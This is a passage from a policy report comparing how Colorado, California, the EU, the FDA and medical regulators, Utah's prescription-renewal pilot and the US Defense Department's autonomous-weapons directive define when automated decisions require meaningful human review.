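Colorado also treats prices and other terms as consequential decisions if they are reasonably likely to limit or effectively deny access. An interest rate that the applicant cannot pay could therefore be a consequential decision in itself, whereas the Commission would leave software that only sets the price of credit off the European list. Colorado's list omits criminal sentencing, where the claim to a human decision is strongest, because the law is a consumer protection measure.

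The long list of exclusions covers routine scheduling, customer service triage, advertising, search, content moderation and narrow procedural tasks. It also covers software that summarises information for a human reviewer, provided the software produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. This last exclusion resembles the European exemption for preparatory tools and has the same weakness.

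Cybersecurity, anti-money-laundering and fraud prevention are also outside the category. Suppose a contractor running a benefits programme uses software that flags a claim as suspicious, and the contractor then suspends payment. The European Commission would treat this software as high-risk. In Colorado, the contractor could argue that the flag is fraud prevention, while the claimant could answer that suspending payment is a separate decision about public benefits, which the flag clearly influenced. The bill's wording allows both readings.

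A general-purpose chatbot is not ADMT if its acceptable use policy prohibits consequential decisions and nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for them. An employer that uses such a chatbot to rank applicants has presumably intended it for a consequential decision and so loses the exclusion. The developer would owe the employer no documentation, because its disclosure duties cover only the uses for which it marketed, configured or licensed the product. The burden would therefore pass to the employer, as it does to customers in Europe.

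Because the category depends on how a tool is used, it can also come to include a tool that people gradually start to rely on. That change would not show up in a European provider's file. Developers must notify deployers of updates likely to materially affect a system's performance, which might prompt a review, but the employer still has to notice that its own staff have stopped checking the tool's output.

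### How much influence is enough

To materially influence a decision under the bill, an output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. The legislature allowed the attorney general to clarify this test, and in August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions.

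Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and the fact that other factors mattered more is not enough to make it de minimis. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is not a "substantial factor", and it may not be one if independent information played a significantly larger role. Suppose a hiring panel bases 15% of each candidate's marks on the software's score and 85% on interviews and work samples. Standard 1 would cover the score. Under Standard 2, the employer has a good argument that the score is de minimis, even though 15% could easily decide between two close candidates.

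Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* predicted that the choice of standard would determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools. Standard 2 fits the bill's wording less well, because "de minimis" ordinarily means trifling, and a factor can be more than trifling but well short of substantial. But Standard 1 would cover almost any score that a manager glances at and takes into account.

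Under both versions, the department would presume material influence if the software ranked, scored or classified the person, the decision-maker reviewed the output before or during the decision, and the outcome was consistent with the output. The deployer could then produce evidence to the contrary.

The department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft on 6 October. The US Chamber of Commerce welcomed the choice, having complained in September that Colorado's definitions were broader than California's (*Comment on Colorado ADMT*). But in its October comments, it objected to the presumption, which applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the software (Crenshaw, 2026). The Chamber argued that the consistency condition therefore "penalizes accuracy" and weakens the incentive to have people review decisions.

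A manager can often agree with a hiring tool without being influenced by it. If the tool and a careful manager each independently pick the best of five candidates 90% of the time, they will agree in at least 81% of cases. As the tool improves, they will agree more often, and the tool will look more influential even if the manager ignores it. But a manager who copies the tool's ranking will also agree with it, and nobody can distinguish the two managers by their choices alone. The employer knows how its manager decided and the applicant doesn't, so it is reasonable to make the employer produce the evidence.

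Privacy and consumer groups had the opposite worry. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay submitted comments on how to define material influence, among other issues. In October, EPIC called the draft rules a positive step but objected that deployers could use several provisions to evade responsibility. A rebuttal that rests on the employer's own records is open to that kind of objection, since a manager can write "reviewed independently" on a form in a few seconds.

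The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter, quotes the main provisions. In his account, the presumption now arises when the software ranks, scores or classifies someone and the employer reviews the result before or during the decision. An employer can now use a decision that departs from the output as evidence to rebut the presumption. If so, the Chamber got the deletion it asked for, but the presumption now also applies to managers who disagreed with the software.

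An employer can rebut it by showing that the person deciding analysed substantial information other than the tool's output, and had the authority, expertise and "time reasonably necessary" to do so. The time condition is a useful addition, since Nevada's five-minute unemployment rulings would probably not meet it.

### Ranking job applicants

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, compares California's rules with Colorado's. California's rules are regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law. They apply only to businesses that have at least about $28 million in annual revenue, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's law has no such thresholds and also applies to nonprofits.

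The larger difference is in the role of the software. California regulates technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a "significant decision" without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, examine it alongside other relevant information, and have the power to decide differently based on that review.

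The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) includes an example of an employer whose software picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview. Suppose the software instead ranks all 87, and a trained manager with authority to decide reads every application and gives equal weight to the ranking and her own assessment. In California, she meets all three parts of the test, so the software does not substantially replace her and the rules do not apply. In Colorado, the tool is covered because the ranking is half the basis for the decision and nothing else played a significantly larger role.

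The result depends on how she works:

| How the manager decides | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the top ten without opening an application | Covered | Covered |
| Gives the ranking and her own reading equal weight | Covered | Not covered |
| Reads everything closely and gives the ranking little weight | Presumed covered, but the employer can rebut this with records | Not covered |
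| Makes her choice before seeing the ranking | Probably not covered | Not covered |

The third row is close to an example in Colorado's adopted rules. As Staney describes it, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and looks at the candidates' AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If an employer keeps good records, the two states' tests are therefore closer than the terms "materially influence" and "substantially replace" suggest.

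Many managers would read only the top 20 applications. On a natural reading of California's test, the software then falls outside the rules for those 20 applicants but not for the other 67, because nobody considered anything about those 67 except their rank. An employer could avoid this by having someone read the remaining applications too, but that would take the time the software was meant to save.

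A rejected applicant's rights differ considerably between the two states. In Colorado, the employer must give notice that it uses the tool, but a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of a rejection, it must describe in plain language the decision and the tool's part in it. The August draft would also require the employer to give specific reasons, including the applicant's score if that was one of them. Citing "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. The applicant can correct factual errors in their data, but not opinions, predictions or scores.

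They can also request "meaningful human review". The bill requires a trained reviewer who has authority to override the decision, considers the available primary evidence, understands the main factors behind the output and "does not default to the system output". This last condition makes automation bias a breach of the law, though the bias will be hard to prove in a single case. Under the adopted rules, the employer must acknowledge the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and the reviewer may not use AI in the review.

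But the right to review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft would have employers consider the harm to the person, its reversibility, the likely value of looking at the evidence, and the cost. These closely match the factors in the formula for when review is worthwhile. The draft presumes that review is reasonable when someone is severely and irreversibly denied a basic need, such as housing. When a shop refuses someone a store card because their credit score is too low, the reviewer need only check that the software worked properly. A rejected job applicant falls between these two cases. An employer that turns away thousands of people a month could argue that it cannot afford to reconsider them all, but it would have to prove this with specific evidence.

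In California, the applicant whose manager gave the ranking equal weight has no protections under these rules. If the employer had taken the top ten, applicants would receive a notice before it used the tool. They could later find out how the system processed their information, what output it produced and how the employer used that output. Businesses must normally also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. But Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for a tool that an employer uses solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A rejected applicant might therefore receive an explanation without being able to appeal to a person.

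That exception makes sense if review exists to avoid harm, because a human reviewer adds little to an accurate test of ability. But it doesn't address the objection of someone who believes they are entitled to a human decision.

California's approach encourages employers to involve a competent person before the decision, when a mistake is easiest to correct. But applicants receive no notice when the employer believes its review is good enough, so they can't easily challenge that belief. Colorado's presumption makes the employer keep evidence, but it creates more paperwork for managers who were already doing the job properly. In the EU, the ranking tool is high-risk regardless of how carefully the manager reviews.

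### Assessing health insurance claims

Suppose a health insurer's software reads a request to pay for an operation and recommends refusal, and a claims handler agrees. The patient may have to pay $40,000 or go without the operation. Colorado's bill explicitly includes claims adjudication in its insurance domain, so the refusal looks like a clear case of a consequential decision.

But a later section of the bill removes most of the protection. Insurers subject to a separate Colorado statute on their use of algorithms and outside consumer data count as complying with the ADMT law in their insurance business. Most of the law also does not apply to "covered entities" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, or to contractors that serve them. Health insurers are covered entities. This exemption depends on the organisation, not the type of decision, so the law's health-care domain does not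 help the patient either. A covered entity gives patients only a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

Neither exemption covers employment. Someone who applies to the same insurer for a job as a claims handler, and is rejected because of an algorithm's ranking, has a right to an explanation and possibly a human review. A patient whose operation the insurer refuses to cover has neither right under this law.

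The legislature did this to avoid regulating insurers twice. The insurance statute prohibits unfair discrimination, and the new bill allows the insurance commissioner to write rules on what insurers must tell consumers. But a ban on discrimination does little for a patient whose medical records the software misread. The claims entry matters mainly for insurers outside both exemptions. The August draft illustrates that entry with a home insurance claim that an administrator's software refuses partly because of where the claimant lives.

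California's list has no insurance domain. Its healthcare domain might cover an insurer's refusal to authorise an operation in advance, since that can amount to denying care. The argument is weaker if the patient has already had the operation and the dispute is about who pays. Even when the refusal comes in advance, the rules don't apply to the software if a claims handler properly examines the file, and the privacy act behind the rules largely exempts patient information that HIPAA already protects.

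In Europe, the Commission's draft guidelines place claims management outside the insurance entry, which covers only risk assessment and pricing. The entry on public benefits could still apply if a public body, or an organisation acting for one, decides who receives healthcare benefits. The same software might then be high-risk in a public health scheme but not at a private insurer. A system that also used the claims to set next year's premium would fall under the insurance entry. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation might also help the patient if the insurer refused the claim automatically, or if the handler did little more than confirm the result.

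A private insurer's claims software could therefore fall outside the main duties in all three places, although a wrongly refused operation can do more harm than a missed job interview. The legislators largely defined their categories to fit around existing regulators and laws, so patients have to know those other laws to find out how they are protected.

### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

Colorado's law may change little in practice in January. The adopted rules were still not final on 3 December, according to Staney. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation he considers fixable. Rejected applicants gain no new right to sue.

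A court order in the xAI case has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that xAI challenged the predecessor law and that the suspension stayed in effect after that law was repealed. Companies will have duties from 1 January, but nobody can yet enforce them.

Business groups had wanted a formal delay. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups used the hearing on 26 October to complain about the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. With its October draft, the department offered only enforcement discretion, saying the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected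 that the statement was not binding and gave companies nothing definite to plan around. The court order gives them a firmer pause, but its length depends on when the judge rules, so they cannot plan around that either.

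## Medical software: how ill the patient is and how much the software decides

Colorado's category depends mainly on how much an output counts in a decision, and Europe's on what the decision is about. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, combined the two factors in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), which uses a grid to grade software from level I to level IV. The grid covers software that has a medical purpose of its own and is not part of a machine such as a scanner.

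### The forum's grid

The rows describe the patient's condition. A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, lasting disability or another serious decline in health. A serious condition usually progresses at a moderate pace, which gives the user time to notice a bad recommendation. A non-serious condition changes slowly and predictably.

The columns describe the role of the software's information. Software counts as treating or diagnosing if its output leads to action immediately or soon. It counts as driving care if it guides the next test or treatment, for instance by picking up early signs of disease, and as informing care if it only sets out options or background. The table shows the levels, with three of the forum's examples.

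| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive care | Inform care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (declares a skin lesion malignant or benign) | III (photographs a lesion to help a doctor diagnose it) | II |
| Serious | III | II (calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose) | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The two skin programs may analyze the same lesion, but they are one level apart because one makes the diagnosis and the other adds to what the doctor already knows. The insulin calculator's level is less certain because the forum treats a serious condition as critical when laypeople use the software without professional support, which would move the calculator up to level III.

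A product's level depends on what its maker says it is for, not on how accurate it is. A lesion program is at level IV whether it errs in one case in ten or one in ten thousand. Greater capability raises the level only when the maker gives the software a larger role. For example, the photographing program would move from III to IV if it improved so much that its maker started to sell it as a diagnostic tool.

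In the earlier formula's terms, the grid reflects L, the loss from an error, and how much the output counts in the decision. It reflects r, the reviewer's chance of catching the error, only to the extent that urgency affects r. The IMDRF lists the transparency of the software's method among the factors that affect patient safety, but doesn't use it to set the level.

### Autonomy and the patients nobody reviews

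The forum filled some of these gaps in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (IMDRF, 2025), which regulators call N81. It supplements the grid with a longer list of features for makers and regulators to describe, including who uses the software, how well they can follow its reasoning, when in a patient's care the output arrives, and how the software changes after release. It assigns no levels of its own.

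The most important addition is autonomy, which N81 divides into four degrees. Non-autonomous software gives a clinician information to consider. Supervised software acts without approval while a person watches and can stop it (a human on the loop). Independent software affects care with no user involved. Conditionally independent software does so only for some results, such as scans it classifies as normal.

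One of the forum's examples shows why that last kind deserves attention. A program reads health records and shows a clinician the patients who probably have prediabetes, an early stage of diabetes. The clinician reviews every flagged patient, which puts a human in the loop for them, but isn't told about the patients below the program's threshold. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have prediabetes, and the program flags 120 people, of whom 80 have it. The clinician can clear the 40 false alarms, but nothing prompts a search for the 20 missed patients. For those 20, r is zero, as it is for job applicants whom software ranks so low that no manager reads their applications.

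N81 also suggests a cautious way to estimate risk. Because experts do not agree on how to calculate the probability that software will fail, the IMDRF says it can help to set that probability to 1 and consider the consequences of failure. This avoids relying on a maker's optimistic error rate, but a real improvement in accuracy does not lower the estimated risk at that step.

### Four criteria in US law

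In the United States, a great deal depends on whether software is a medical device at all. If it is, it comes under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which may require a review before sale. In 2016 Congress took some clinical decision support software, meaning programs that help with choices about diagnosis and treatment, out of the definition. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

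1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, lab results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

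None of the criteria mentions how ill the patient is. Under FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient can be outside device regulation if it shows the doctor the studies behind the ranking. A program that diagnoses a sinus infection from the sound of a cough is a device. Both would probably be at level II on the forum's grid, because the first informs care for a critical condition and the second diagnoses a non-serious one.

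The fourth criterion gives makers a reason to explain their products. The FDA's guidance describes a program that ranks treatments for depression much as the cancer program ranks drugs, but this one is a device because the doctor cannot see the full studies or which of them best match the patient. By the same reasoning, a program that is not a device could become one if a new version were more accurate but harder to follow. The criterion concerns what the maker intends the doctor to be able to do, so a program can meet it even if a doctor with ten minutes per patient never opens the studies.

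### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA has changed how it interprets the criteria, which Congress has left unchanged. On 6 January 2026, it replaced its 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, with new guidance, which it reissued with a small correction on 29 January. Neither version is binding.

The biggest practical change is for software that gives a single answer. In 2022 the FDA held that a specific diagnosis, treatment or risk score fails the third criterion because it directs the doctor's judgment instead of supporting it. Under the new guidance a specific output still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules (a policy called enforcement discretion) if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The guidance's examples include a program that recommends one particular antibiotic.

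Under the old rule, if one treatment was clearly right, a maker could stay outside regulation by adding inferior options to make a list. But the new condition is vague. An analysis in the National Law Review points out that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. Doctors can often choose among several antibiotics, and a prediction of heart disease, another of the agency's examples, is not a choice between options. The FDA seems to intend a wider exception than its wording suggests.

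The agency also moved its discussion of automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth. In 2022 it warned that users are more likely to accept a single answer than to think through a list. The 2026 text omits that warning and keeps only the point that urgency makes the bias worse. Both versions cite the same 2004 conference paper. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's briefing, criticises the agency for relying on a source that predates widespread smartphone use. That criticism is fair, but it supports consulting newer experiments on clinicians as much as it supports relaxing the rule.

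Law firms disagree about where time pressure fits in the FDA's revised guidance on clinical decision support software. Covington reports in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA moved it from the third criterion to the fourth. Cooley describes it as spread across both.

The guidance itself mostly supports Covington. In the 2022 version, software for urgent decisions failed both the third and fourth criteria, so the FDA had no need to add time pressure to the fourth. On 6 January the agency removed time pressure from its definition of the third criterion but left in a stray reference to it, which the National Law Review analysis noted. The correction of 29 January deleted that reference.

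The insulin calculator makes the change clear. In 2022 the FDA gave time pressure as one of its reasons for failing the calculator under the third criterion. In 2026 the calculator fails the third because its user is a patient, and the fourth because the decision is time-critical. (The forum had put it at level II partly because time is not normally critical.)

Cooley's reading still has some basis. Many of the FDA's examples fail "Criterion 3 or 4" because they combine a specific output with time pressure, and the enforcement discretion under Criterion 3 does not cover urgent software. Whichever criterion it fails, software for urgent decisions remains a device, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check it. Covington notes that the FDA has still not defined "time critical", though the agency's examples give a rough idea. It treats software that predicts heart trouble within 24 hours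 as a device, but does not intend to regulate software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant.

### A sepsis warning under each set of rules

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose a hospital's software checks each patient's record for signs of sepsis and sounds an alarm if it finds them. A doctor then decides whether to start treatment.

The condition is critical on the grid. The column is less certain because the forum puts detecting a disease under "diagnose" but identifying its early signs under "drive care". Level IV fits better because the alarm calls for immediate action, but a maker that describes its product as an early-warning aid could argue for level III.

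The alarm is a device under both versions of the FDA's guidance, which use almost the same example. Under the 2022 version, it failed the third criterion because it gives a specific diagnostic output that supports an urgent decision. Under the 2026 version, it fails "Criterion 3 or 4" for the same reason. If it also analyses hourly heart-rate readings, it fails the first criterion, because the FDA regards such readings as a pattern.

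Only the reasoning changed for the alarm. But suppose the same company sells a second program that recommends one antibiotic after a doctor finds an infection.

| Software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds an alarm for sepsis | Device | Device |
| Recommends one antibiotic for an infection that is not urgent | Device | FDA does not intend to enforce the rules, if the other conditions hold |
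| Recommends one antibiotic for a patient in septic shock | Device | Device |

In the middle row, the doctor makes the same decision in 2026 as in 2022, with the same information and the same risk of choosing the wrong drug. The product has gone from regulated to effectively unregulated because the FDA now accepts software that gives a single answer when there is time to check it. The last row differs from the middle row only in urgency. A maker can keep its program in the middle row by stating that it is not for emergencies, but a busy hospital may well use it for both urgent and non-urgent patients.

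### Emergency triage in Europe

A triage system, which decides who sees a doctor first, can be high-risk under either of the AI Act's two routes. The European Commission's draft guidelines put software that prioritises emergency patients on the Annex III list if it does so without clinical assessment or diagnosis. The same condition applies to a chatbot that sorts people in a mental health crisis by urgency.

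Software that assesses a patient's illness has a medical purpose, so it comes under the EU's medical device law and can be high-risk under the Act as a regulated product. Software that only orders a queue may not be a medical device, yet a patient it places too low could die in the waiting room. This gap is probably why the Act also includes such software in its list of high-risk uses.

Suppose one program sorts patients by the complaint a receptionist types in, placing chest pain above a twisted ankle. Another analyzes each patient's heart trace and predicts who will deteriorate. The first is a listed use, and its provider assesses it. The second is a medical device, and is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to check it. If a new version of the first program starts to interpret symptoms, it will probably be treated as a medical device instead of a listed use.

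The boundary is hard to apply because putting chest pain first is already a clinical judgment that somebody wrote into the software. The draft draws a similar line for emergency calls. A program that transcribes a call and picks out important words is not listed as high-risk, but one that detects the same words to rate the emergency is.

### Approving changes before they happen

Regulators have to decide what to do when software improves after they have approved a device. The FDA uses predetermined change control plans, for which Congress gave it explicit authority in December 2022. The maker submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

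The sepsis company might plan to retrain its alarm every six months on recent patients. The company could commit to testing each version on records from hospitals that supplied no training data, and to releasing only versions that catch at least 85% of cases without raising more false alarms. To later have the software order the antibiotics itself, the company would need to go back to the FDA, because that is a different use.

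These plans are a sensible way to keep a fixed approval from holding back a better product. They deal mainly with p, the software's error rate, and much less with r. Nurses may check less as the alarm improves, and a plan would reveal this only if the company had promised to measure it. The plans also apply only to devices. If the FDA is not enforcing the rules against the antibiotic program, its maker can retrain it at any time.

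### The dispute over looser rules

*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, presented the January changes as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Supporters also have a legal argument. According to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, Senator Bill Cassidy considered the 2022 guidance a departure from the statute. His view has some support on time pressure, because Congress did not mention urgency in the third criterion, and it fits more naturally under the fourth, which is about whether a doctor can check the software. Cooley adds that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their careers.

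The way the FDA made the change is harder to defend. Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* recounts that the agency rejected a petition against the 2022 guidance in January 2025, defending positions that it relaxed a year later. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA relaxed them without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

On 7 January, it also withdrew its guidance on how to evaluate medical software clinically, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The decision-support guidance it reissued three weeks later still refers makers to the withdrawn document. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026) reports that Makary has said a new AI framework is on the way, so some of this may be temporary.

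The patient-safety objection is that a doctor who checks one recommendation at a time cannot tell whether the software works. When the 2022 guidance came out, a supporter told MedTech Dive that it could protect patients from software that fails or that systematically keeps some groups from the care they deserve. The article mentions evidence that pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, read too high in patients with darker skin. Researchers at Sutter Health linked these inaccurate readings to hours of delay before Black COVID-19 patients received oxygen. Software that uses the readings could repeat the error, and each doctor would see a plausible number and recommendation.

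The objection about bias seems stronger than the one about single answers. A doctor can judge whether an antibiotic suits a patient, and adding worse drugs to the list doesn't help. But only someone with data on many patients can find a bias in the software, and FDA review was one of the few times a maker had to produce such data. The agency could have relaxed the rule on single answers and still asked makers to publish their error rates for different groups.

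### Renewing prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

These rules all assume that a clinician usually makes the final decision. In January 2026 Utah began a trial meant to let software make that decision without a clinician. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy relaxed its rules for Doctronic, a health technology company whose software renews prescriptions. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce described the programme as the first of its kind in the country and argued that it would let people with chronic conditions renew their medicines faster.

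The design of Utah's programme limits the harm a mistake can do. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), in *JAMA Health Forum*, reports that the programme covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and that doctors review the software's output for the first 250 patients. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) adds that the programme excludes high-risk medicines and that the software passes uncertain cases to a clinician.

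In May, the state published results from the first five months of the pilot. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So in about 6 or 7 of every 100 cases, the doctor disagreed with the software's recommendation to renew. Some of those disagreements may have been trivial, and two doctors would not always agree either.

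The results come from the phase in which doctors still reviewed everything, so they do not show how the software performs alone. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and automation bias may have made them agree with the software more often. The state has since started an independent review.

A small trial also can't rule out rare but dangerous errors. If doctors checked 250 patients and found no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, about 1,200 of every 100,000 patients would be affected.

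Utah's medical regulators objected to the trial. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the AI office in April. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the clinicians responsible for licensing said the trial had blindsided them.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require that the software have access to the health records kept by a patient's regular doctor. A patient might not mention a recent kidney test showing that a drug is unsafe for them, but the record would show it. The office weighed this against the information clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair, since a rushed doctor may not look at the record either.

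Software that renews a blood-pressure prescription would probably be at level II or III on the forum's grid, because it treats a condition that is not critical. That is no higher than a sepsis alarm that a doctor must act on, even though the renewal need not involve a doctor. N81 distinguishes the two by their degree of autonomy.

The federal position is also uncertain. The FDA says that software that gives recommendations to patients instead of professionals is a device. Once doctors stop reviewing renewals, Doctronic's product would seem to fail the third criterion. Utah could reply that renewing a prescription is the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but its agreement with Doctronic can only relax Utah's own rules.

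## Weapons: human judgment when there are seconds to decide

The FDA treats urgency as a reason for stricter rules, because a hurried doctor can't check what the software recommends. The US Department of Defense treats it, in some cases, as a reason for looser ones. It allows some weapons to fire without anyone's approval, and it exempts certain defensive weapons from its most demanding review because an incoming attack may leave no time for a person to approve each shot.

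### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's policy is *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find candidates, track them, and steer itself to the chosen one. Under the directive, a weapon that selects its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it is "operator-supervised" but still autonomous.

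Suppose a drone operator marks a truck on a screen, the enemy jams the radio link, and the drone follows the truck and hits it. The drone is semi-autonomous. If a software update then lets it look for a different truck when the first one disappears under a bridge, it becomes autonomous, even though its body and warhead haven't changed. To cover changes like this, the directive requires a new review when an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially.

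Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise what the Department of Defense calls "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. A commander can exercise judgment hours before an attack by deciding where to switch a weapon on, for how long and against what. The weapon must then stay within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request instructions.

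In *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* (2023), Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic objected that the update left the key phrase as unclear as before. The objection has merit, since two commanders could read the phrase very differently and both comply. The directive relies on officials to settle the meaning case by case. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 update created a working group from several Pentagon offices for this review. High-level officials can waive the review for urgent military need.

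Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists the other exemptions:

- operator-supervised weapons that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on installations and their personnel (a saturation attack sends more missiles than the defenders can handle one by one)
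- systems that defend vehicles, ships or aircraft with people on board
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and robotic vehicles
- weapons that apply non-lethal, "non-kinetic" force, such as jamming, to equipment

The first and third exemptions cover only "materiel targets", meaning objects such as missiles and drones. An exempt weapon must still meet the directive's other requirements, including those on testing and human judgment.

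The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year to keep up with AI's capabilities. The deadline passed in early September. At the end of that month, the Xinhua correspondent 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relayed a *Washington Post* report that the government had not yet published an updated version, so the 2023 text was then still the latest public one.

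The update could be small. In 2023 an official told DoD ManTech that an earlier revision was "a clarification, not a major change". Michael Horowitz, who oversaw that revision at the Pentagon, supports another, but he writes in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that everything depends on its substance.

### A ship at sea and a street in a city

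The radar on the warship from the start of this report detects a missile skimming the waves at 300 metres per second when it is 27 kilometres away, which leaves 90 seconds. If twelve arrive together, an officer who must approve each shot has 7.5 seconds per missile, and less once the interceptors' flight time is subtracted. In the review formula, the loss caused by delay, d, is the ship and everyone on it.

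The setting also makes the machine's task easier. Few things at sea move like an anti-ship missile, the defenders only have to consider objects heading for the ship, and the crew can turn the weapon off when the threat passes. The correct target is usually a missile, which has no one aboard.

Now suppose a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, is searching a city for armed men. The man it finds may be a policeman, or a fighter trying to surrender, and there may be a family behind the wall. No sensor reading can resolve these questions as clearly as speed and heading show whether an object is a missile. Waiting also usually does much less harm here. The commander may lose the target but can often find it again, whereas nobody can undo the strike. If the man is about to fire on a patrol, however, waiting is more dangerous, and the case is somewhat closer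 to the ship's.

The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) uses a similar pair to explain the American view that the amount of human input should vary. Its authors, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, also give the best reason to worry about that view. They cite accounts of Lavender, a system that reportedly generated tens of thousands of potential human targets for Israel's forces in Gaza. Operators often spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike, and the reported error rate was 10%. (Israel's military has denied using AI to identify militants.)

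Under the directive's definitions, a system like that isn't an autonomous weapon, because a person approves each target. But if those accounts are right, no missile was coming at the operators. They were short of time because there were so many targets and commanders wanted them approved quickly, and an army can change both of those things.

When there are only seconds to decide, either the machine or the people using it can make the error. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them.

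### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, went wrong in the other direction during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. US Central Command's investigation found that the Patriot's operators had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi ballistic missile.

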